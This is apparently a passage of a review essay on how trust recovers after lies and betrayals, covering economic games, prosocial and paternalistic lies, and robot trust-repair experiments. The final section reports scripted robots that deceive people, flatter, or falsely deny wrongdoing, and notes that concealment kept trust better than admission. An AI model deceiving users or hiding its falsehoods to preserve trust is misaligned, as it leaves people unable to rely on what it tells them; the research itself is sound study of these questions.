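The researchers scripted every lie in that experiment, so it can't show how real liars behave once the other player knows. The earlier study *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) let participants choose their own lies. In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a pot of money. If the responder accepts, they split the pot that way. If she rejects the offer, the proposer gets nothing and she gets a small fallback payment.

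Business students in 110 pairs played four rounds with pots of $27, $47, $25 and $13. In some pairs the responder did not know the size of the pot, so the proposer could send a message that made a low offer seem fair. Proposers misled responders in 60 of 440 messages, including 48 that stated a false amount. After round 2, the researchers told some responders how large the first two pots had been. The students had expected to stop there, but then played two more rounds with the same partner.

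| Proposer's conduct in rounds 1 and 2 | Pairs | Share of pot offered in round 3 | Offers accepted in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled, and the responder found out | 11 | 50% | 36% |
| Misled, and the responder never found out | 14 | 45% | 79% |
| Did not mislead, past pots revealed | 30 | 47% | 77% |
| Did not mislead, past pots not revealed | 19 | 45% | 82% |

Responders rejected most of the exposed liars' offers, although these offers were if anything slightly more generous than the others. Revealing the pots made little difference when the proposer had been truthful, so the information alone did not cause the rejections. But the result depends on seven rejections among only 11 exposed liars, and the test of whether revealing the pots mattered more for liars than for truthful proposers fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

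Punishing liars cost responders money. Those who knew that the proposer had deceived them earned an average of $6.45 in round 3, compared with $11.05 for those who had never found out. Boles and colleagues expected exposed liars to apologise more and raise their offers more than undiscovered liars, but found no reliable evidence of either. Liars apologised only seven times in the last two rounds, too few to analyse, although five of those apologies came from liars whose partners knew about the deception.

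Rejecting an offer is not quite the same as withholding trust, because accepting it carries no risk. A responder who accepts $12 receives $12, however dishonest the proposer is. She may reject the offer to punish him, or because she doubts his claim that $12 is half the pot. She also learned from the revelation how much he had kept, and may have been angry about that as well as about the lie. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people will pay to punish a known liar than that they stop relying on him. It also followed the pairs for only two rounds after the exposure.

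### How far "never" can be taken

The claim that trust never fully recovers after a lie rests on Schweitzer and colleagues' curve, and it depends first on what counts as full recovery. Every participant saw the partner keep all the money twice. No group had a partner who was fair throughout, so we don't know how much trust such a partner would have earned. Trust stayed lower among participants who had also been lied to than among those whose partner had only kept the money. But it did recover to its starting level, since 52 per cent of deceived participants would pass money in the long run, slightly more than the 46 per cent who passed in the first two rounds among participants who received no message.

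The undeceived participants may not have recovered fully either. Passing fell sharply when the researchers announced the last round. The estimates imply that, among participants who received no later message, the chance of passing fell from 97 per cent in round 6 to 58 per cent in round 7 for a typical undeceived participant, and from 59 to 17 per cent for a typical deceived one. Both groups had apparently been relying on the partner's interest in keeping the game going, and many expected him to take the money again once that interest was gone.

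The data strongly support the claim that trust had not recovered after three fair returns, but the claim that it "never" recovers is a guess about rounds that nobody played. Participants had seen three fair returns when they made their choice in round 6, and the gap in that round was 36 points, with a standard error of 7. The long-run gap is an extrapolation from four rounds with a standard error of 17 points, so the lasting gap could be anywhere from about 4 points to about 70. The curve also has to level off at a ceiling, so it would miss a recovery in which trust rose quickly at first and then rose slowly over fifty more rounds.

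Other features of the design could make the damage look larger or smaller than it would be elsewhere. The partner lied twice, the second time while asking participants to overlook the first lie, so a single exposed lie may do less harm. But participants could watch him behave well without risking anything themselves. Schweitzer and colleagues admit that this favours recovery, because a person who walks away from a liar normally sees none of his later honesty. The players were also anonymous students, nearly all between 19 and 22, and the researchers thought betrayal might have more severe consequences in an established relationship than between strangers.

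A comparison with honest mistakes would need a further group, whose partner meant to return the money and failed, perhaps by misreading the form.

### Cheating at the start and cheating later

The partner in that game cheated before doing anything else, which may be the worst time to cheat. In *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot*, Lount, Zhong and colleagues (2008) varied when the partner cheated, included players whose partner never cheated, and followed the recovery for 30 rounds. Their game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

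The participants, 138 students in one experiment and 108 in another, read a short text on the benefits of cooperation and then played over a computer with a programmed partner they believed was a person. The partner defected in two consecutive rounds (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12) or not at all. After the defections, it cooperated 30 times in a row. With ten rounds left, participants learned when the game would end. Lount and colleagues treated cooperation after this announcement as a measure of trust, because participants had fewer and fewer rounds left in which to punish a partner who defected.

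| When the partner defected | Cooperation in last ten rounds, first experiment | Cooperation in last ten rounds, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 83% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 61% |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 82% |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 86% |

Only an immediate betrayal had lasting effects. Participants whose partner had cooperated for ten rounds before defecting were soon cooperating as often as those whose partner never defected. Some earlier evidence suggested that a later betrayal hurts more, possibly because there is more trust to lose. Lount and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Bottom and others in which defections after 15 rounds of cooperation caused stronger emotions and a larger drop in cooperation than defections after five, but that study did not test an immediate betrayal.

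A possible reason comes from the second experiment, in which students rated the partner and their own anger immediately after the defections and again later. An immediate betrayal caused the most anger, but the differences in anger faded and did not explain later cooperation. The first impression of the partner did explain it, at least statistically. Once the analysis accounted for that impression, the timing of the defections no longer predicted cooperation at the end. Campagna, Mislin and colleagues note in *The (mostly) robust influence of initial trustworthiness beliefs on subsequent behaviors* that theories of trust disagree about whether such early beliefs fade or last.

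Even the later betrayals may have had a lasting effect. In the first experiment, participants rated the partner's trustworthiness at 6.28 out of 7 if he had never defected, but at only 5.07 if he had defected in rounds 11 and 12, although they cooperated with him just as readily. On the last round, when they had nothing to gain by keeping him friendly, 62 per cent cooperated with a partner who had never defected and 49 per cent with one who had defected late, but this difference was not statistically significant. When Lount and colleagues pooled both experiments and all three kinds of betrayal, they found less cooperation on the last round after any betrayal than after none, with *p* = 0.04 on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the result is suggestive but not enough to show that broken trust can never be completely restored.

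These betrayals were defections, not lies, so they don't show how long distrust of a liar lasts, but they do affect how to interpret the trust game. All of Schweitzer and colleagues' participants were betrayed at the start, so timing can't explain why the deceived ones recovered less trust. But the size of the difference in recovery may be specific to relationships that begin with a lie. Neither experiment included a partner caught in his first lie after ten fair rounds, who would already have made a good impression. Lount and colleagues also suggest that the early betrayal may be why the apology failed in the trust game when apologies had helped in other studies.

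Lount and colleagues' results also cast doubt on Schweitzer and colleagues' other conclusion, that trust recovers well after selfish behaviour without a lie. In the prisoner's dilemma, two silent defections at the start still reduced cooperation after at least 20 rounds of good conduct. The measurements differ, because Lount and colleagues looked at the rounds after players knew the end was near, when cooperation is harder to sustain. But if an openly selfish start can also have lasting effects, lying and selfishness differ only in how much they damage trust.

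### Whether people think that others can change

The same betrayal affects people differently. Haselhuhn and colleagues (2015) observed that researchers studying trust repair had concentrated on what the offender does and had only recently begun to study the person deciding whether to trust again. One way such people differ is in whether they think a person's basic qualities can change.

Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Wood (2010), in *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, found that beliefs about whether moral character can change affect trust recovery. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, they first steered volunteers towards believing that character can or cannot change, then had them play a game with breaches of trust and attempts to make amends. After an apology and a run of trustworthy behaviour, people who believed that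 character can change were more likely to trust the partner again. This makes sense, because good conduct is evidence of reform only to someone who thinks reform is possible.

People who believe in fixed character can lose less trust than others when they first discover a deception, so they are not simply less forgiving. In *Perceptions of High Integrity Can Persist After Deception* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer, Kray and colleagues, 2017), by the same researchers, people who thought negotiators' abilities are fixed still regarded their counterpart as honest after learning of his deception, while people who thought those abilities can develop thought less of him.

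An earlier working paper, *Beyond Belief* (Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Kray, 2008), reports figures from an experiment of this kind, in which 94 business students negotiated by email in 47 pairs over the sale of a property. The seller wanted to sell only if nobody would develop the property commercially. The buyer planned to build a hotel and had instructions not to reveal this. Before negotiating, each student read an essay arguing either that negotiating ability can develop or that it becomes fixed and changes little. Sellers rated the buyer's integrity after the negotiation and again after learning about the hotel.

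| Essay the seller had read | Buyer's integrity before the revelation | Buyer's integrity after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability can develop | 4.48 | 3.04 |
| Ability is fixed | 3.99 | 3.79 |

Sellers who had read that ability is fixed also saw less deception in what the buyer had done, and the revelation barely changed how much they thought he had misled them. Haselhuhn and colleagues attribute this to an effort to protect a first impression. On their account, a seller who believes people do not change concludes that a buyer who seemed decent must be decent, and so must have had a harmless reason for his silence about the hotel.

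This explanation would account for both results. In the negotiation, sellers formed an impression of the buyer before they learned of any deception, and believing that people's qualities are fixed protected that impression. In a game where the breach comes early, the first impression is bad, and the same belief would preserve it. So how easily someone with this belief loses trust may depend on whether she learns of the lie before or after she has formed a good opinion of the liar. The same difference in timing mattered in Lount and colleagues' experiments.

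The negotiation is weaker evidence about lying than its description suggests. The essays concerned bargaining skill, not moral character, so the belief in this study differs from the one in the 2010 experiment. Research assistants who read the emails found deception, including by omission, in only 43 per cent of the negotiations. By their count, more than half the sellers had not been deceived about the buyer's wish to build a hotel and were reacting to the news of it. Only 14 of the 47 pairs agreed on a sale, so few sellers had sold a property because of a false belief.

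Before the study ended, the researchers told the sellers that the buyers had been instructed to keep quiet, and asked again how much they trusted the buyer. Sellers who had read that ability can develop trusted their buyer more than they had just after learning of the deception. Those who had read that ability is fixed did not change their ratings, but they had lost little trust to begin with.

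## Lies told for the benefit of the person deceived

The lies in the money games all served the liar. Well-meant lies, or prosocial lies, help separate distrust of lying from distrust of greed because they are both dishonest and generous. In *Prosocial lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) used them to argue that earlier research, including Schweitzer's own trust game, had blamed deception for damage that selfishness may have caused.

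### A lie that pays the listener

Most of their experiments begin with a coin flip. One player, the sender, sees that the coin has landed on heads and tells the other player, the receiver, either "heads" or "tails". The receiver then names a side, knowing only that her choice will determine what they both earn. If she names the correct side, the sender gets $2 and she gets nothing. If she names the wrong side, he gets $1.75 and she gets $1. The sender knows these payoffs and that most receivers believe the message, so he can expect that saying "tails" will lose him 25 cents and earn her a dollar.

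In the first study, 121 people played the receiver online, and 89 per cent of them named the side the sender had told them. The researchers then revealed everything the sender had known, so participants learned whether he had lied and what the lie had been worth to them. Next they played one round of a trust game with him. They could keep $1 or pass it to him. If they passed it, it became $3, and he could return half or keep it all. Of those he had lied to, 56 per cent passed the dollar, compared with 32 per cent of those he had told the truth. Participants had noticed the lie, rating the liar's deceptiveness at 5.37 out of 7 and the truthful sender's at 2.88.

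People who trusted a liar after benefiting from the lie may simply have been returning a favour, so Levine and Schweitzer had 257 people in a laboratory learn how a sender had treated somebody else. Of those who saw the sender lie to help that person, 39 per cent trusted him, compared with 21 per cent of those who saw him tell the truth. Participants were also not just compensating the liar for money he lost by lying. In a study with 293 people, a lie that cost the sender nothing raised the share who passed him money from 37 to 69 per cent, and a lie that earned him an extra 25 cents raised it from 36 to 59 per cent.

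In all these comparisons, however, the honest sender's message left his partner with nothing. The results show that people prefer a kind liar to someone whose honesty hurts others, but they don't show that lying builds trust. Two further studies addressed this by reversing the payoffs for half the participants, so that the truth helped the receiver and the lie hurt her. The online study also included people who never learned what the sender had done.

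| What participants learned about the sender | Passed money, laboratory (312 people) | Passed money, online (974 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Told a truth that helped his partner | 47% | 66% |
| Told a lie that helped his partner | 48% | 71% |
| Nothing about his choice | not included | 47% |
| Told a truth that hurt his partner | 26% | 28% |
| Told a lie that hurt his partner | 24% | 22% |

Whether the sender helped or hurt the partner changed how often participants passed money by more than 20 percentage points in the laboratory study and more than 40 in the online study. Lying changed it by a few points at most, and not reliably in either direction. Lying affected trust ratings more. In the laboratory study, these averaged 3.05 for liars and 3.46 for truthful senders, although participants passed money to both equally often. In the online study, participants gave the kind liar and the kind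 truth-teller equal trust ratings, but rated the selfish liar lower (1.73) than the openly selfish sender (2.18).

That last pair also compares a lie with an openly selfish act, but the effect is much smaller than Schweitzer and colleagues found. One possible reason is that participants here had only read about a stranger losing a dollar, whereas those in the earlier game had lost their own money. Another is that participants here made only one decision. The gap in the earlier game appeared only as trust recovered, so measuring a single decision could miss most of the harm.

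### Trust in someone's goodwill and trust in his word

A person who passes money in a trust game has to believe that her partner will share it, but she doesn't have to believe anything he says. Levine and Schweitzer therefore devised the Rely-or-Verify game, in which a player decides whether to believe a statement.

The listener must report whether the amount of money in a jar of coins is odd or even, and earns $1.50 if she is right. The speaker knows the answer and sends her a message, which may be false. She can rely on it, or pay 50 cents to learn the true amount.

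| | Listener relies | Listener verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Message is true | Listener $1.50, speaker $0.75 | Listener $1.00, speaker $0.50 |
| Message is false | Listener $0, speaker $1.50 | Listener $1.00, speaker $0 |

Suppose the amount is even and the speaker says it is odd. If the listener relies on him, she reports "odd" and earns nothing, while he earns $1.50. If she verifies, she reports "even" and keeps $1 after paying the fee, and he earns nothing.

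The listener has to choose before she knows which row of the table she is in. If she thinks the message has a chance *p* of being true, relying on it earns her $1.50 × *p* on average and verifying it always earns her $1, so she should rely on it only if *p* is above two-thirds. Game theory predicts that purely self-interested players would settle where neither gains by changing, with the speaker telling the truth two-thirds of the time and the listener relying on the message 40 per cent of the time. (The article's main text gives the speaker's figure as one-third, but its appendix derives two-thirds.) When the listener relies that often, the speaker earns 60 cents on average whether he lies or not.

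In the main study, 457 people first learned how a sender had behaved in four coin-flip games with four different partners. The sender had either lied every time, which earned each partner $1, or told the truth every time, which earned each partner 25 cents. Lying cost him money in two games and made him money in the other two, so he earned $5.75 in total either way. Participants then played either the trust game or the Rely-or-Verify game with him.

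The same four lies increased participants' trust in the sender's goodwill but reduced their trust in what he told them. In the trust game, 57 per cent passed money to the kind liar and 40 per cent to the harsh truth-teller. In the Rely-or-Verify game, 37 per cent relied on the liar's message and 57 per cent on the truth-teller's.

The kind liar was trusted less only in comparison with a man who had proved his honesty. In a pilot study, only 31 per cent of participants relied on a speaker they knew nothing about, which was not reliably different from the kind liar's 37 per cent. He had therefore failed to gain the trust that the truth-teller gained, but was no less believable than a stranger. This comparison is rough, partly because the pilot took place in a laboratory and the main study online. The truth-teller's record was also unusually convincing, since in two of the four games he told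 a truth that cost both him and his partner money. Everyday honesty may earn less trust.

Surprisingly, many participants did not expect the sender's goodwill to carry over to the Rely-or-Verify game. In this game, a speaker who wants to help the listener has to tell her the truth, because a false message can only cost her money. If participants had seen the sender's earlier lies purely as a way of helping people, they should have expected him to be truthful now. Many evidently thought that someone who lies readily might lie here too, or that he would lie for an extra 75 cents despite his kindness.

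When a person depends on someone else for information and can't check it, they need to be able to trust that person's word. A well-meaning liar has most reason to lie when the news is bad, which is often when the listener most needs to know it. Suppose that 20 of a doctor's 100 patients have a tumour. If she always tells the truth, a patient who hears that his scan is clear can stop worrying. If she tells 10 of the 20 that their scans are clear, to spare them distress, then 90 patients hear good news and 10 of those 90 have a tumour. If she tells all 20 the same lie, a patient learns nothing from her good news that he didn't know before the scan, even if nobody doubts her kindness.

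This loss of trust can be hard to see in behaviour. If the listener in the Rely-or-Verify game could not verify, she could only follow the message or guess, and guessing earns 75 cents on average. She would do better to follow any message she thought more likely to be true than false. She would then rely on speakers she would otherwise have paid to check, and an observer who counted only her choices would conclude that she trusted them more.

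### When the liar has to guess what is good for the listener

The coin-flip lies were clearly kind, because everyone prefers a dollar to nothing. Someone who praises a colleague's poor presentation is less sure of doing good, since the colleague might have preferred criticism that helped him improve. A paternalistic lie is meant to help the listener but relies on the liar's assumptions about what is best for her. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018) studied such lies in *Paternalistic lies*, using seven experiments with 2,260 participants.

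The paper is a chapter of Lupoli's dissertation, *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (2018). In five of the experiments, participants received a true or false message about a coin flip, learned the truth, and then rated the sender's moral character from 1 to 7. The lie got some participants two lottery tickets instead of one, and replaced others' prize with one that people in earlier tests had found about equally attractive.

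| Effect of the lie on the participant's prize | Sender told the truth | Sender lied |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets instead of one (first experiment) | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| A safer gamble swapped with a riskier one (first experiment) | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| A McDonald's gift card swapped with a Whole Foods one | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| Two tickets instead of one (third experiment) | 4.50 | 4.70 |
| $10 today swapped with $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 |

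Deceived people judged paternalistic liars much more harshly than truthful senders. The researchers varied which prize went with the lie, so the low ratings don't reflect a dislike of one prize. Deceived people forgave the lies that brought an extra ticket, but neither experiment found a statistically reliable preference for those liars over honest senders. Part of the contrast comes from the honest senders, who were rated lower when their honesty deprived the participant of a ticket.

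In another experiment, people were less satisfied with a prize they received through a lie, even when it was the one they wanted. Lupoli and his co-authors first asked 223 people whether they would prefer $10 immediately or $30 in three months. Those who later received a prize through a lie rated their satisfaction at 4.65 out of 7, against 5.49 for those who received it through the truth. The difference was about the same among people who got the prize they had asked for.

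The liars and the people they deceived also disagreed about motives. In a pilot study, 44 of 148 senders lied, and the liars agreed on average that they had picked the message that was best for the receiver. Receivers of such lies doubted this, and were more likely than those who heard the truth to say that the sender had violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted.

A liar could try to remove doubt about his motive by stating it. In an experiment with 528 people, some received a note along with the sender's message, saying he was trying to get them the outcome he thought they would want. Participants could then take money from a $10 prize the sender might win, without gaining anything themselves. They took an average of $1.97 from liars and $1.23 from truthful senders, and the note made no reliable difference to either amount. The note raised the liars' average moral rating from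 4.31 to 4.74, still below the truthful senders' average of 5.28. Because the note arrived with the lie, the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the same explanation after discovering the lie.

Participants in Levine and Schweitzer's studies could see that the liar meant well, because the researchers showed them exactly what the liar knew and what each message would pay. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to rely mainly on the liar's own account of why they lied. Levine and Schweitzer cite a 2013 study by Wang and Murnighan in which people saw little benevolence in some lies meant to help others, such as a lie to a medical patient, and trusted the liar less.

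### Lies that people say they want

People accept some lies about matters less clear-cut than money. Levine (2022), in *Community standards of deception*, found that people consider deception ethical, and want others to deceive them, when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. She identified eight unwritten rules about when people consider deception ethical.

In one participant's example, reported by the University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, the participant asks a friend whether an outfit looks all right. The participant would want the truth at home, while there was still time to change, but not once out for the evening, when it could only ruin the night. By the same test of whether the listener can use the information, a doctor would be wrong to hide a treatable tumour. Levine told the school that speakers often approve of lies that listeners reject, but that the two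 sides largely agree when a lie prevents unnecessary harm.

These results concern approval of the lie. The earlier *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) also concerns approval, and found that people judged liars more ethical than truth-tellers when the lie earned its target money. But people who approve of a lie may not believe the liar next time. The participant who was grateful for a lie about the outfit might still ask a different friend before a job interview. The experiments on paternalistic lies come a little closer to measuring trust, because their moral ratings included whether the sender was trustworthy, but participants never had to depend on the sender again.

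Only the 2015 experiments followed the lie with a decision to trust, and each participant made only one such decision, so they can't show how fast trust recovers after a well-meant lie or the level at which it settles. Levine and Schweitzer suggest that the harm may build up over time, as people stop believing even the kind lies of someone with a reputation for dishonesty.

In the coin-flip experiments, participants also believed that the liar was a person. If their reactions carry over to machines, a chatbot that praises a student's weak essay to spare her feelings is in much the same position as the colleague after the presentation. She might still trust it even though its maker profits from contented users, since people in the 2015 studies trusted senders whose lies benefited both sides. But those participants could see that the listener had gained, and a student who discovers that the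 praise was false may feel that she lost a chance to improve the essay. Even if she accepts that the chatbot's designers meant well, she will probably need it to answer a question next, and she will have to decide whether to rely on the answer or check it.

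## Experiments with robots that err and robots that lie

Most experiments on trust in robots involve robots that make mistakes, and very few involve robots that lie. In the experiments on mistakes, a robot takes a wrong turn or fetches the wrong box, and researchers test whether an apology or an explanation makes people willing to use it again. This work is still relevant to lying because it shows how people respond to a machine's own account of what went wrong, which is often the only information available to someone who discovers that a machine has told them something false.

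### When to apologise for a mistake

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had people follow a robot through an office building simulated on their computers. The robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour around another room. A fire alarm sounded, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, although a marked emergency exit was about equally close. In the emergency, 71 per cent of participants who had been led directly followed the robot, compared with 24 per cent of those who had been taken on the detour.

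Some of the robots that had taken the detour also displayed a message. An apology or a promise shown on arrival at the meeting room did not reliably increase the number of people who followed the robot in the emergency. Similar words shown during the emergency raised that number to about the level for the robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble did not have this effect, so the late messages did more than attract attention. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "next time" has little effect because there may be no next time, while a promise about the present emergency is definite. The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies, since the difference between the early and late apology was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

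The late message most relevant to lying also worked. The robot told participants that its exit was closer. The two exits were about equally far away, but participants accepted the claim without checking it. The robot had lost their trust through an error and regained their reliance with a statement that was at best unfounded. Participants never learned this, so the experiment can't show how finding out would have affected their trust.

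Robinette and colleagues based their messages partly on Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game, which they say showed that people forgive an honest mistake after a promise but do not forgive a deception. But nobody in that game made an honest mistake, so the comparison that the robot literature took from it was not tested there.

### Three wrong boxes

A robot with a fault will probably make the same mistake again, and each repetition weakens the previous apology. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan studied this in a virtual warehouse. *Having the Right Attitude* (2022) describes a version with 100 participants, in which a robot fetched ten boxes one at a time. The participant compared each box's serial number with the correct one on a monitor, then accepted or rejected the box. Participants gained a point for each correct box loaded and lost one for each wrong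 box. The robot's third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong.

After each error, the robot apologised, promised to do better, explained that the serial number had been wrong, or denied the error. In a comparison group, it stayed silent. The effect of the messages, especially promises, depended on how much participants liked the idea of working with robots.

*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested the same four repairs in a larger experiment, which had 240 participants according to the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*. After three errors, none of the repairs had fully restored the robot's overall trustworthiness, or its perceived ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore perceived benevolence, about equally well. Denials were consistently the least effective.

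It is easy to see why denial failed here. In the 2022 version, the robot claimed to have picked the correct box while the participant could see that the serial numbers didn't match. Denial helped job applicants and companies only while it might be true, and the robot's was plainly false. This denial was also the closest the robot came to lying, although a participant could take it for another malfunction.

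Robert told the university that the results support the saying "three strikes and you're out", and Esterwood warned that robots risk losing trust permanently. That goes further than the experiment allows. If the errors come at the third, sixth and ninth of ten boxes, participants see two correct boxes between errors and only one after the last. A robot that is wrong three times in ten has also earned a lower rating for ability, whatever it says. The results show that a robot's words can't keep trust at its original level while the errors continue, but not where trust would settle if the errors stopped. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), Esterwood's overview of this research, acknowledges that the results don't explain how repeated violations weaken a repair.

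Even after a single error, the evidence is mixed on whether a robot's apologies or explanations repair trust. Esterwood and Robert reviewed earlier robot studies and counted three in which apologies repaired trust, three in which apologies made no difference and one in which they reduced it. Explanations worked in one study and failed in three. Some of the variation may come from the robot's appearance. In an earlier box-fetching study, *Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021), participants worked with either a humanlike or a mechanical robot. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robots who goof*, explanations restored perceived integrity more easily when the robot was humanlike, but a humanlike robot seemed less benevolent than a mechanical one when it made the same promise.

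### A robot that breaks its promise

To compare incompetence with dishonesty, researchers need a robot that does the same harm for different reasons. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) did this with a shooting game in *I Don't Believe You*. Each of their 82 participants, mostly students, sat opposite a small humanoid robot called Echo and competed with it for points by shooting asteroids on a tablet. Players occasionally received a power-up, which they could use either to destroy all the asteroids on the screen or to freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Freezing the opponent earned participants about 58 points on average, compared with about 90 for destroying the asteroids, so the main reason to choose it was to hurt the opponent.

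Before the third of ten rounds, Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but it froze them during that round anyway. For half the participants it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and for the other half it celebrated. At the end of the round it either apologised or claimed that it hadn't pushed the button. Participants received their own power-ups in rounds 4, 6 and 9, and rated the robot after the game.

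| Echo's reaction, then its later statement | Participants who froze Echo in round 4 | Trust in Echo (out of 7) | Agreement that Echo lied (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button", apology | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| "Wrong button", denial | 29% | 2.73 | about 5.7 |
| Celebration, apology | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Celebration, denial | 60% | about 3.2 | 5.05 |

The two approximate figures are not published, but they follow from the averages that are.

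The human pattern held only in part for Echo. In the tax-return experiments, people preferred an apology for incompetence and a denial of dishonesty. Echo's trust ratings differed in the same directions, and the interaction was statistically significant. However, when Sebo and colleagues compared the groups directly, an apology clearly did better than a denial only after the supposed accident. The small advantage of denial after the deliberate breach could easily be due to chance.

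Behaviour did not follow the human pattern. Participants were about twice as likely to freeze a robot that denied what it had done, whether it had called the act an accident or celebrated it. Sebo and colleagues suggest that freezing Echo was an immediate reaction, while the ratings came later and were more considered. Participants' explanations support this, as many who had frozen the robot mentioned wanting to get back at it. As with the rejected offers in the ultimatum game, participants gave something up to retaliate, which is not quite the same as distrust.

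The anger soon passed. In round 4, 45 per cent of those who had seen Echo celebrate froze it, compared with 21 per cent of those who had heard it claim an accident, but there was no reliable difference in rounds 6 and 9. Participants' own promises seemed to have a more lasting effect. Of the twenty who said they had promised not to freeze Echo, 90 per cent never did, even though Echo had already broken its side of the bargain, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Participants chose whether to make a promise, so those who did may simply have been more trusting.

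The two robots that apologised offer the closest comparison between a lie and a mistake. Participants trusted the one that had broken its promise deliberately 0.66 of a point less, a difference that was only just significant. The comparison is blurred because participants leaned towards calling Echo a liar even when it apologised and said the breach was an accident. Some probably didn't believe its excuse. A broken promise also isn't always a lie, since someone can make a promise sincerely and then change her mind. Echo's script had always included the breach, but it is unclear whether that makes the promise the robot's lie or the researchers', the same difficulty that arose earlier with the shop's chatbot.

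The best-liked version of Echo scored only 3.54 out of 7. Participants rated it only once, at the end, so the experiment can't show how far their trust fell or how much of it the apology restored.

### Error or deliberate risk

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students go on simulated military missions with a partner whose job was to lead them past hidden explosives. Halfway through, a bomb went off a few metres ahead. The partner then said either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had knowingly chosen a risky route to save time. Every student heard each explanation once, on separate missions. Half the students had a human partner and half had a four-legged robot, both shown on a screen. Kox and colleagues measured trust before the explosion, after it and again after the explanation.

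| Explanation and rating (out of 5) | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error: ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error: benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error: integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice: ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice: benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice: integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before students learned why the bomb had gone off, their ratings fell by similar amounts on both missions. Perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels after students heard that the robot had made an error, but integrity stayed low and benevolence fell further after they heard that it had made a choice.

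The partner that chose the risky route openly admitted what it had done, but students thought worse of it than of a partner whose equipment had failed. This result concerns deliberate disregard for someone's safety, and it suggests that deception may not account for all the damage done by a deceptive robot. Some students blamed the sensor and went on trusting the judgement of the robot that carried it, so reporting a hardware fault may excuse a robot much as pressure from a boss excuses an employee.

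Kox and colleagues expected people to be harder on robots than on humans for errors and easier on them for bad intentions, as some earlier research suggested. They found no difference between the human and robot partners on any measure of trustworthiness, but with 22 students in each group, they could have missed a modest one. The human partner also did not seem very human to the students, who rated its human-likeness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the robot.

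In a thesis based on 743 online observations, Zhang (2021) found that participants distinguished less clearly between robots' competence and integrity violations than theories about people would predict. This matters because a machine's lie does the damage of an integrity violation only if people recognise it as one.

### The false police warning

Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, studied a robot that deceived people outright. Their participants, 341 online and a smaller group in person, drove a simulated car with a robotic assistant. They were rushing a friend to hospital, and the friend would die if they took too long. The assistant warned that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival, participants learned that there had been no police, and the story had them ask the assistant why it had given false information. It gave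 one of five replies:

- It apologised for deceiving the driver.
- It apologised for the deception in more emotional terms and asked for forgiveness.
- It apologised and explained that it had feared reckless driving and had used the deception to slow the driver down.
- It said only that it was sorry.
- It announced that the car had arrived, and neither apologised nor admitted anything.

None of the replies fully restored trust. The bare apology, which did not mention deception, came closest. Among the replies that admitted the deception, the one that explained it came closest.

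Comparing the plain admission with the bare apology comes close to testing lies against mistakes, because the two differ by only a few words. The drive, the false warning and the regret were the same, but only the admission told drivers that the robot had meant to mislead them. Drivers who heard the bare apology could still suppose that a sensor had failed. Rogers and colleagues think that most people do suppose this, because they expect machines to malfunction but not to lie. If they are right, a robot loses more trust when people know its falsehood was deliberate than when they take it for a fault. The test isn't perfect, because nobody told the drivers who heard the bare apology that there had been a fault, and some of them may have guessed the truth.

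The drivers knew that the warning was false but not that it was a lie, and the bare apology worked by leaving them with that misunderstanding. In the terms used here, the lie was never exposed, so the apology did not repair trust in a robot known to have lied. It would therefore be a mistake to treat it as advice for designers. Only the replies that admitted the deception tested repair after a known lie, and they did worse than the bare apology.

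The misunderstanding also has practical consequences, because a driver who blames the sensor will have it replaced, and the assistant will be just as likely to deceive her on the next journey. If she later reads the system's logs, she will find a lie followed by an evasion. Rogers and colleagues did not test the effect of that discovery, but Kim and colleagues' second experiment, in which the accountancy board exposed false denials, suggests how much trust she could lose.

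Sebo and colleagues also found that concealment benefited the robot. Participants who had watched Echo celebrate were more likely to call it a liar if it then apologised for breaking its promise (6.50) than if it falsely denied breaking it (5.05). In both experiments, a machine that admitted to deliberate wrongdoing gave people a reason to think badly of it that they might not have settled on by themselves.

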